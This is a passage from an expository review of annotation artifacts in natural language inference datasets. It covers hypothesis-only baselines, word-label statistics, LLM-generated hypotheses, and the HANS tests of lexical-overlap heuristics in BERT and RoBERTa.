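In Proebsting and Poliak's sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, the word "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in the hypotheses, and 84% of these occurrences, or about 1,467, are in contradictions. A third of the pairs are contradictions, so about 582 occurrences would be expected there if the word were unrelated to the label. The ratio of 1,467 to 582 is 2.52, and its natural logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is 0.92. A PMI of zero would mean that the word carries no information about that label, and a negative PMI would mean that the two occur together less often than expected. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, or 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

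Any word that appears only once in the dataset also reaches this maximum. Gururangan's group therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. This reduces the PMI of a word that occurs once from 1.10 to less than 0.01, but reduces that of "sleeping" only from 0.92 to 0.83.

The words with the highest PMI fit the recipes. In SNLI, "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" indicate entailment, while "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" indicate contradiction. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. MNLI has few photo-like scenes, so its cues are more abstract. "Some", "something" and "various" indicate entailment, "because" and "popular" indicate neutral, and "nothing" indicates contradiction.

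Each cue covers few pairs. Even "sleeping" appears in only about 1.3% of SNLI hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple classifier on only the ten most informative words, and on SNLI it barely beat the majority baseline. The 67% accuracy of fastText must therefore come from many cues, most of them rare or weak, so the leak is hard to remove by banning a few words.

Pairs of adjacent words can be even more revealing. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted them in the SNLI training data and ranked them by a relative of PMI that gives more weight to frequent pairs. These are some of the highest-ranked:

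| Word pair | Occurrences | Label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | contradiction | 100% |
| nobody has | 340 | contradiction | 100% |
| are sleeping | 1,513 | contradiction | 94% |
| at home | 1,848 | contradiction | 93% |
| a human | 1,236 | entailment | 93% |
| is outdoors | 1,554 | entailment | 88% |
| on vacation | 403 | neutral | 92% |
| a tall | 1,199 | neutral | 90% |

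Workers wrote all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" as contradictions. Most of the captions describe people doing things, so a worker who needs a false sentence about "A boy in a large pool" can write "Nobody is in a pool". The phrase doesn't always signal a contradiction in English, since "Nobody is on the beach" would follow from a caption about an empty beach.

Hypotheses such as "Now Paul will score twice", which the IMPLI annotators wrote for the idiom "think twice", contain none of these markers. A model that relies mainly on such words to detect non-entailment would be unlikely to label these hypotheses as non-entailed.

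### Which datasets leak

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak et al. (2018) trained hypothesis-only models on ten datasets, using a neural sentence encoder that predates BERT. They grouped the datasets by origin. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In "judged" datasets, people only labeled sentence pairs that came from elsewhere, usually from a program. In "recast" datasets, a program converted examples from another language task into NLI pairs. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, except for MNLI, which uses the matched development set.

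| Dataset | Origin | Pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis-only model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.4 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
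| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

In both elicited datasets, labels are easy to guess from the hypothesis alone, as one would expect if the writers' habits are to blame. Beyond that, Poliak and colleagues saw no clear relation between a dataset's origin and how easily its labels can be guessed. The four datasets without a gain are also the four smallest, so the model may have had too few examples. For MPE, there is separate evidence that the cues are weak. "Sitting", one of its most label-specific words, occurs with contradiction 51% of the time, whereas the corresponding words in SNLI occur with a single label more than 80% of the time.

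The gains also have different causes. In SPR, general knowledge is enough to tell that the hypothesis "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The hypothesis-only model beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%, which came from a model with access to the premises. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from statistical quirks because using knowledge of the world is a legitimate part of understanding language, even if such pairs barely test inference from a premise.

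In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. A program made the hypotheses by replacing words, and wrong replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak's group inspected samples of 50 hypotheses. Of those the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. So a dataset can have artifacts even if no person wrote its hypotheses.

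### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples. When the models follow the instructions written for crowd workers, the labels become even easier to guess from the hypothesis. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A BERT model that received only the hypotheses reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. Language models appear to use fewer strategies for writing hypotheses and repeat them more often. For example, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of the hypotheses containing "swimming" are labeled as contradictions.

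Some of the patterns that reveal the label in GPT-4's hypotheses also appear in those written by people. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on human-written hypotheses alone and tested it on GPT-4's, it scored 88%, higher than its score on new hypotheses by people.

Instructions that rule out known cues make labels harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked two recent language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, to write two sets of NLI pairs. For one set, the models followed MNLI's instructions and saw examples from its training data. For the other, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 54.3% on MNLI, 65.5% on the new pairs in MNLI's style, and 41.9% on the pairs written without the cues. In the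 MNLI-style set, 39% of the contradictions contain a negation word. The set written without the cues has only 148 pairs, so the margin of error is about eight points and the classifier's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

### What a hypothesis-only score proves

A score well above the majority baseline proves that the hypotheses contain information about their labels. The score is a lower bound on how much they contain, because a better classifier may find more. On SNLI, the small ELECTRA encoder that Román Jaimes trained scored 61.6%, less than the much simpler fastText. On MNLI, a large T5 model scored 61.7% in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), about eight points more than fastText.

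The hypothesis-only score does not prove that a model given both sentences uses the leak. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI probably comes from spurious correlations, but this does not follow, because a full-input model may get the same pairs right by comparing the premise with the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples with give-away cues. Without the relevant context, the person can only learn the cues, but with the full examples they may still learn to do the task properly.

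To test whether models rely only on the hypothesis, researchers took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking the ox in a green field, so the pair is a contradiction. In the new premise, she is on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the pair is an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both pairs.

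A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI pairs got about 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs right, so it was clearly using the premise. It did worst on pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment, getting 42% right. Srikanth and Rudinger found that the model overrides the cues in the hypothesis in many cases but not all.

Elazar and colleagues got a less favourable result on MNLI. They took pairs that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, which makes the correct label neutral. Depending on the model, the predicted label changed in 47% to 82% of cases. In the rest, the model still predicted that the hypothesis followed from, or contradicted, an unrelated premise. RTE, a smaller dataset from the early entailment challenges, has hypotheses that reveal less about the label. Models trained on it changed their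 prediction at least 97% of the time.

A strong leak does not always lead to this behaviour. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, Elazar's group found that models could score very well from part of the input, yet models trained on the full input changed their answer in about 98% of cases or more when part of it was replaced. The SNLI and MNLI results are also compatible, since the datasets differ and a rewritten premise is a different test from an unrelated one. A hypothesis-only score is a good reason to check whether a model relies on the leak, but the check has to test the full-input model. Researchers can also compare that model's accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right and pairs that it gets wrong, mainly to estimate score inflation.

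### Artifacts that the test cannot detect

A dataset may be full of artifacts even if a hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building datasets with obvious flaws that this test does not detect.

One modified version of SNLI contains three copies of each pair, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. A model given both sentences can get everything right by using the label name in the premise.

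A premise-only model would expose that trick, so they also built a version in which neither sentence is enough. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
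| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. One code word therefore leaves all three labels equally likely (*p*(label | one code word) = 1/3), and both code words together determine the label (*p*(label | both code words) = 1 for the correct label).

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model got wrong. With the full premise, BERT reached 88.3%.

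One of the new correct answers was for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera". In the full premise, the boy is smiling at the camera. The training data contain several similar pairs, with a child smiling at a camera in the premise and a child crying in the hypothesis, so "camera" and "crying" together indicate a contradiction. Feng's group count the whole gain as artifacts because they regard the noun as useless to a human reader, which seems a little too strict. In another of their examples, the word is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and a person could reasonably guess that the train is a toy. Some of the 4.5 points may reflect weak but real evidence about the scene.

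The same problem affects datasets that have been filtered to remove easy examples. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected the answers to defeat a group of simple classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. BERT received the full input and solved the dataset easily.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with *SEA-NLI*, their dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. They banned simple negation in contradictions and words like "might" in neutral hypotheses, and limited the differences in length. They also removed every pair that either a bag-of-words classifier or a fine-tuned encoder labelled correctly. Prompted language models scored below chance when given only the hypothesis. However, removing the pairs that classifiers get right tends to push scores below chance by itself, and a model that has not trained on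 a dataset's hypotheses cannot have learned cues specific to it. The low scores are encouraging, but they do not rule out artifacts, especially ones that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

Artifacts that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis are more relevant to the idiom pairs. One is the number of words the two sentences share, which a hypothesis-only model cannot measure.

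## The habit of treating shared words as entailment

A crowd worker who needs a sentence that follows from "Finally she turned back to him" can drop two words and write "She turned to him", which is a real entailed hypothesis in MNLI. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers may have overused the premise's words in this way to save effort. The habit associates the label "entailment" with lexical overlap, the degree to which premise and hypothesis share words.

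### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues describe three rules that a model could learn from this association. They call these rules heuristics because each often gives the right label but is not a valid form of inference.

| Heuristic: predict "entailment" if the hypothesis... | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: ...uses only words from the premise | "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge" |
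| Subsequence: ...is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent: ...is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

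The two lexical overlap pairs have the same hypothesis, and their premises contain the same words in a different order. A model that ignores word order has to give both pairs the same label, so it will get one of them wrong. In the failing subsequence pair, the doctor danced, although the words "the actor danced" appear consecutively in the premise. The constituent pairs differ in one important word, since "before" implies that the actor slept and "if" doesn't.

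The three heuristics are nested, because every clause of a premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore also make the mistakes of the subsequence and constituent heuristics, but a model that follows only the constituent heuristic could still handle "The actor paid the judge" correctly.

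### Why MNLI rewards them

McCoy's group searched the MNLI training data for pairs where the heuristics apply and counted how often the label agreed with the heuristic's prediction. The last column shows shares calculated from their counts.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share labelled "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
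| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Only a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, so a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise is a strong sign of entailment.

The 261 contradicting pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning another superficial rule, predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else, where it is right 94% of the time. That leaves at most 128 contradicting pairs, in a training set of 392,702, that no such rule covers. One of them is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

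The benchmark score does not show whether a model relies on the overlap heuristic, because the heuristic applies to only 0.6% of the training pairs. A model that always followed it would get 0.07% of all training pairs wrong as a result. If the development set has the same proportions, that is six or seven errors in nearly 10,000 pairs, so learning how word order affects meaning would hardly raise the score.

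McCoy's group looked only at MNLI, but they conjectured that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would make the heuristics attractive, since the shortage of counterexamples probably comes from how people write hypotheses and not from a particular genre. SEA-NLI, a newer dataset, has a similar pattern. On its unfiltered version, Chomphooyod and colleagues got 57% of the three-way labels right from word overlap alone, guessing "entailment" for the highest values, "contradiction" for the middle ones and "neutral" for the lowest. Removing the easy examples lowered this to 40%. Entailing pairs still had the most overlap, with 41% of their distinct words appearing in both sentences, compared with 34% for contradictions and 30% for neutral pairs.

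### The HANS challenge set

MNLI contains too few counterexamples to test whether a model has learned the heuristics, so McCoy's group generated their own. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) consists of 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. Each heuristic has ten templates, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, and a program filled every template with 1,000 different combinations of words. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

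The researchers took several precautions so that a failure would be easy to interpret:

- The vocabulary consists mostly of people and of things that any of them could do to any other. A model therefore can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student".
- Some templates depend on how a particular verb works. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could only know this if it had seen "believed" followed by a clause. Every such verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each of the constructions it needs.
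- The pairs for a broad heuristic never fall under a narrower one. In the lexical overlap pairs, for example, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of premise words.

The four models tested were all trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence word by word, and SPINN builds a sentence's meaning along a parse tree supplied with its input. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT.

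| Model | MNLI test set | Non-entailing: lexical overlap | Non-entailing: subsequence | Non-entailing: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the entailing pairs. They predicted "entailment" for nearly everything in HANS, as they would if they had learned the heuristics. BERT's accuracy over the whole set is therefore about 55%.

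BERT's few successes are concentrated in certain templates. It correctly labelled half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran" as non-entailing. But when the second sentence repeated the main clause instead of the "unless" clause, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" and "The doctors helped the bankers", BERT always wrongly predicted entailment. It also scored 0% on the simplest template, in which the subject and object trade places.

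That 0% comes from a single trained model and is unusually low. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but their accuracy on the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives the results for each of the five templates.

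| Premise / non-entailed hypothesis | Original BERT | Mean of 100 runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 0–66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% | 41% | 4–76% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 18% | 33% | 9–67% |
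| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% | 45% | 12–72% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 0–4% |

Some fine-tuned BERT runs can usually tell "The senators mentioned the artist" from the reverse, but others never do. The runs fail much more consistently on passives. On the other two heuristics, the 100 models averaged 5% (subsequence) and 13% (constituent), and the best scores were only 14% and 24%.

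The same tendency occasionally shows up in MNLI itself. In one pair from the development set, a character leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows a horse called Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two animals: "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle." All 100 models got this pair wrong.

### How people do on HANS

Sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran" are awkward, and failures on a challenge set would be weak evidence about models if people failed it too. McCoy's group therefore collected judgements from Mechanical Turk workers and from three linguists who knew nothing about the project. The workers' accuracy averaged 76% and the linguists' 97%.

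The workers found HANS difficult. They averaged 76%, while an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman had measured 92% for the same population on MNLI. The 76% also excludes 105 of the 200 participants, whom the researchers discarded for failing at least one of ten control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. Haste may explain some of the remaining errors, since the workers spent about nine seconds on each pair. But psycholinguists have long known that some of these constructions mislead careful readers too. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in a 2001 experiment answered that Jerry had played the violin.

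The workers and the models make different kinds of errors. The workers got 75% of the entailing pairs and 77% of the non-entailing pairs right. In signal detection terms, they have a *d′* of about 1.4 and a *c* of almost zero, so they sometimes misread the sentences but don't lean towards either answer. The original BERT has a *d′* of about 0.8 and a *c* of about −1.6, so it leans strongly towards entailment. (These values are calculated from the average accuracies on the two labels.) If people were using the overlap heuristics, they would also make most of their errors on the non-entailing pairs.

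The linguists' 97% is the better estimate of what is achievable, although each of them judged only about 114 test pairs. A score that high makes it unlikely that the labels in HANS are wrong or unclear.

### Data or architecture

A model could fail on HANS because of what MNLI contains or because of how the model works. McCoy's group thought that the data was mainly to blame, at least for BERT. Their argument has three steps:

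1. BERT has information about grammatical roles. In tests by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, it did well at choosing verb forms that agree with the subject of a sentence, for which it must at least tell the subject from other nouns.
2. Fine-tuning probably did not erase that information, because MNLI is tiny compared with the text BERT saw in pretraining.
3. BERT therefore most likely "knew" who did what to whom in the HANS sentences, but MNLI had not made it clear that this matters for inference.

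The second step is an assumption, but it can be tested. Min and colleagues called this account the Missed Connection Hypothesis and contrasted it with the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, which holds that pretraining never gave BERT the necessary grammatical information. If only a connection is missing, a few examples of one construction should establish it, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. When Min and colleagues added about 400 pairs with swapped subjects and objects to MNLI, or 0.1% of the data, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. It also improved greatly on relative clauses, which the added pairs were not designed to teach. But it still got at most 13% of the non-entailing passives right, even with three times as many added pairs. The missing connection thus seems to explain most of the failures on lexical overlap, but BERT may not have learned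 what it needed about passives from pretraining.

Another experiment suggests that the bias comes from the fine-tuning data. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested BERT before any fine-tuning by turning NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, with the missing word between the two sentences, and found no bias towards either label. A few training examples were enough to produce a bias towards "entailment", though choosing examples with balanced overlap partly prevented it.

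If a shortage of counterexamples is the cause, models should do best on the heuristic for which MNLI has the most. HANS keeps the three kinds of pair separate, so subtracting the rows of the MNLI table from each other gives the relevant counts: 189 counterexamples for lexical overlap alone, 14 for subsequences that are not constituents, and 58 for constituents. The average scores of the 100 BERT models are in the same order, at 28%, 5% and 13%, but three numbers can easily fall in the same order by chance. Most of the 133 negation pairs probably belong to the 189, because removing "not" from the middle of a sentence leaves words that were not all adjacent in the original. Without these pairs, lexical overlap would have about as few useful counterexamples as constituents do.

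The data cannot be the whole explanation, though. McCoy's group noted that SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs, although all three had trained on the same examples. They concluded that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a model with grammatical structure built in can use it. SPINN's advantage is small, and much of it seems to come from predicting "entailment" less often overall. SPINN got 11% of the non-entailing constituent pairs right, ten points more than ESIM, but its accuracy on the entailing ones was six points lower. Averaged over the two labels, it beat ESIM by only two points.

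The 100 BERT runs are stronger evidence because they had the same training data, architecture and pretrained weights, yet some models mostly rejected subject-object swaps while others accepted every one. MNLI must be compatible with both ways of labelling such pairs, and small chance differences in training determine which one a model learns. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the models fall into two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups occupy separate "basins" of the loss, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them, so continued training in small steps is unlikely to move a model from one group to the other.

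### The same test in 2026

BERT and RoBERTa are still common test cases for methods that try to reduce reliance on overlap, so researchers keep measuring how the untreated models do on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned the smaller version of each on MNLI three times. Their results for the non-entailing pairs, with standard deviations across the runs, were:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
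|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5% (± 9.8) | 1.4% (± 1.2) | 5.3% (± 0.9) | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa | 80.5% (± 5.5) | 30.2% (± 6.7) | 40.7% (± 4.4) | 74.5% |

BERT did even worse than in 2019. This may partly reflect the training settings, since Ravuru and Srivastava used very large batches, which meant fewer than 2,000 weight updates instead of the usual 37,000 or so. Rajaee and colleagues used small batches and got an average of 29% on the non-entailing pairs. The spread among the 100 earlier runs is another reason to be cautious about any single figure for BERT.

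RoBERTa's result is harder to explain by MNLI alone. It has nearly the same architecture as BERT and learned from the same NLI pairs, but it rejects four out of five of the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs. The training settings differed somewhat, but the main difference is RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining. Better pretraining apparently helps a model learn the role of word order from the few MNLI examples that depend on it. Pretraining is therefore a cause alongside data and architecture, and McCoy's group had already noted that it might explain BERT's advantage over the three older models.

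RoBERTa still relies on the heuristics, labelling 70% of the non-entailing subsequence pairs and 59% of the non-entailing constituent pairs "entailment". Its overall score is close to the crowd workers' 76%, but nearly all of its errors are on non-entailing pairs, while theirs were spread evenly across entailing and non-entailing pairs. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two much larger language models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39% and 45% of the non-entailing pairs right.

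### How much overlap it takes

Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so the set cannot show how models handle pairs that share most but not all of their words. It also cannot show whether the models respond to overlap at all or simply predict "entailment" for short, odd sentences about senators and bankers.

Rajaee's group addressed both questions with natural sentences. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on the whole of SNLI, and sorted the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. These are the accuracies for some of their groups:

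| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT: entailing | BERT: non-entailing | RoBERTa: entailing | RoBERTa: non-entailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Under 20%, but not none | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |

The models fail on ordinary captions with complete word overlap much as they do on HANS. One such pair is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug". The odd style of the HANS sentences therefore can't be the main reason for the failures. RoBERTa does worse on these captions than on HANS, possibly because non-entailing pairs with complete overlap are so rare that a large share of them are mislabelled.

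Models are much more accurate on non-entailing pairs when the hypothesis contains even one word that is not in the premise. When the overlap is high but incomplete, BERT gets 83% of these pairs right and RoBERTa 93%. Rajaee's group concluded that the bias towards "entailment" exists only at complete overlap, and that it reverses at low overlap, where both models miss many true entailments that use different words.

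That conclusion is right about where most of the errors are, but overlap also has a weaker effect below 100%. As overlap rises from under 20% to just under 100%, BERT's rate of wrongly predicting "entailment" rises from 3% to 17%. Ravuru and Srivastava found such an effect more directly. In their MNLI sample, a third of all pairs were entailments, compared with 54% of pairs whose shared words amounted to more than half the length of the shorter sentence. They then had a language model reword pairs to reduce the overlap without changing the correct label. For three measures of partial overlap, this lowered the predicted probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and both BERT and RoBERTa were affected. The rewording often removed other cues too, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of overlap alone.

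The difference between complete and partial overlap matters for the idiom pairs because many of their non-entailed hypotheses contain at least one word that is not in the premise. For example, "Now Paul will score twice" shares four of its five words with "Now Paul will think twice", so none of the three heuristics strictly applies to it.

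## When a correlation counts as spurious and when a model relies on it

To say that models "exploit the spurious cue" of lexical overlap is to make three claims at once:

- Overlap predicts the label in the data.
- A trained model uses overlap when it chooses a label.
- Using it causes errors that matter.

A cue can predict the label without a model relying on it. Part of the input is often enough to predict the label better than chance, but Elazar and colleagues found that whether a model trained on the full input relies on such cues depends on the task and the dataset. A model can also rely on a cue and lose almost no accuracy. Always following the overlap heuristic barely lowers accuracy on MNLI but greatly lowers it on HANS, where the heuristic gives the wrong label for half of the pairs.

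### Correlation with the label

The simplest definition of a spurious correlation depends only on the data. Ravuru and Srivastava call an attribute *a* spuriously correlated with a label *y* if P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), that is, if the label is more or less common among examples with the attribute than in the data as a whole. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, compared with 89% of those whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so by this definition such word overlap is spuriously correlated with entailment.

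This definition is easy to apply because it only requires counting, but it also covers features that carry real evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava analysed a sample of film reviews in which 84% of those containing "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible" were negative. People use these words to express a low opinion of a film, so the correlation is not an accident of data collection.

Other definitions are meant to exclude such cases. In *Focus on This, Not That!*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in every test distribution. Overlap meets this condition too, because only half of the pairs in HANS are entailments. But "terrible" would also meet it if somebody collected enough sarcastic reviews, so whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which test sets one admits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language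 Processing* (2021) instead gives a causal definition, which traces spurious correlations to a further factor linked to both the feature and the label in the training data. For negation in NLI, that factor is the crowd workers' habit of negating a sentence to contradict it, and the correlation is absent from text that people write under more natural conditions.

In most of these examples, a spurious correlation is one that holds in the data but does not by itself justify the label. This definition covers both useless features and features that are merely insufficient, and the difference is important.

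### Competency problems and the z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend the broad statistical definition for tasks meant to test language understanding. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. With three labels, this means *p*(label | word) = 1/3 for every word and every label.

Gardner et al. argue that a competent speaker never relies on a word alone, because context can reverse what any word contributes. "Amazing" can follow "not", or the writer may be sarcastic. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use it. But the correlation reflects how often people use the word, not how words combine into meanings, so a test of understanding has to remove it. This view is intuitive for NLI, where it would be strange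 if the word "cat" in one of two sentences indicated whether one follows from the other.

They also explain why real datasets fall short of this standard. Suppose a writer draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels and discards an example with probability *r* whenever a certain word appears in it with the "wrong" label. The "right" label then appears on 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples that contain the word. This share is 50% if the writer discards nothing, 67% if *r* is one half and 100% if *r* is 1. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 50%.

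To detect it, Gardner's group use a z-statistic, which measures how far an observed share lies from the expected one, in units of the variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples with the feature, *p̂* is the share of them with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. For complete lexical overlap in MNLI, *n* is 2,419, *p̂* is 0.892 and *p*₀ is 1/3, so the denominator is about 0.0096 and *z* is about 58. Gardner's group tested 28,000 words in SNLI and set their threshold so that even one word would rarely exceed it by chance, which works out to a *z* of about 5. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) report in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* that 2,368 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs containing the word "nobody" are contradictions, which gives a *z* of about 68.

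Unlike pointwise mutual information, the z-statistic accounts for how often a feature occurs. A word that occurs three times, always with the same label, has a *z* of only 2.4. A word that occurs 50,000 times and has a given label in 36% of cases has a *z* of about 13, although 36% is less than three percentage points above chance. The test therefore picks up many common words that a ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss. In SNLI, "for" and "to" are the strongest cues for neutral, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose.

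*z* grows with the number of examples as well as the strength of the correlation, so a high *z* does not necessarily mean a strong correlation. The constituent heuristic is right more often than the overlap heuristic in MNLI (95% against 89%), but its *z* is lower, at about 42, because it applies to fewer pairs.

A *z* of 58 also does not show that the correlation is unjustified. Gardner's group mostly treat single words as the simple features that should be uninformative, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Overlap is a relation between the two sentences, so the argument about "cat" does not apply to it. If overlap were uninformative in an unbiased source, their model of biased writing, extended to three labels, implies that writers discarded about 94% of the non-entailing pairs with complete overlap. Alternatively, sentences built from another sentence's words may follow from it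 more often than other sentences do. It is hard to say which is right because there is no natural population of premises and hypotheses to compare MNLI with.

### Informative features and invariant labels

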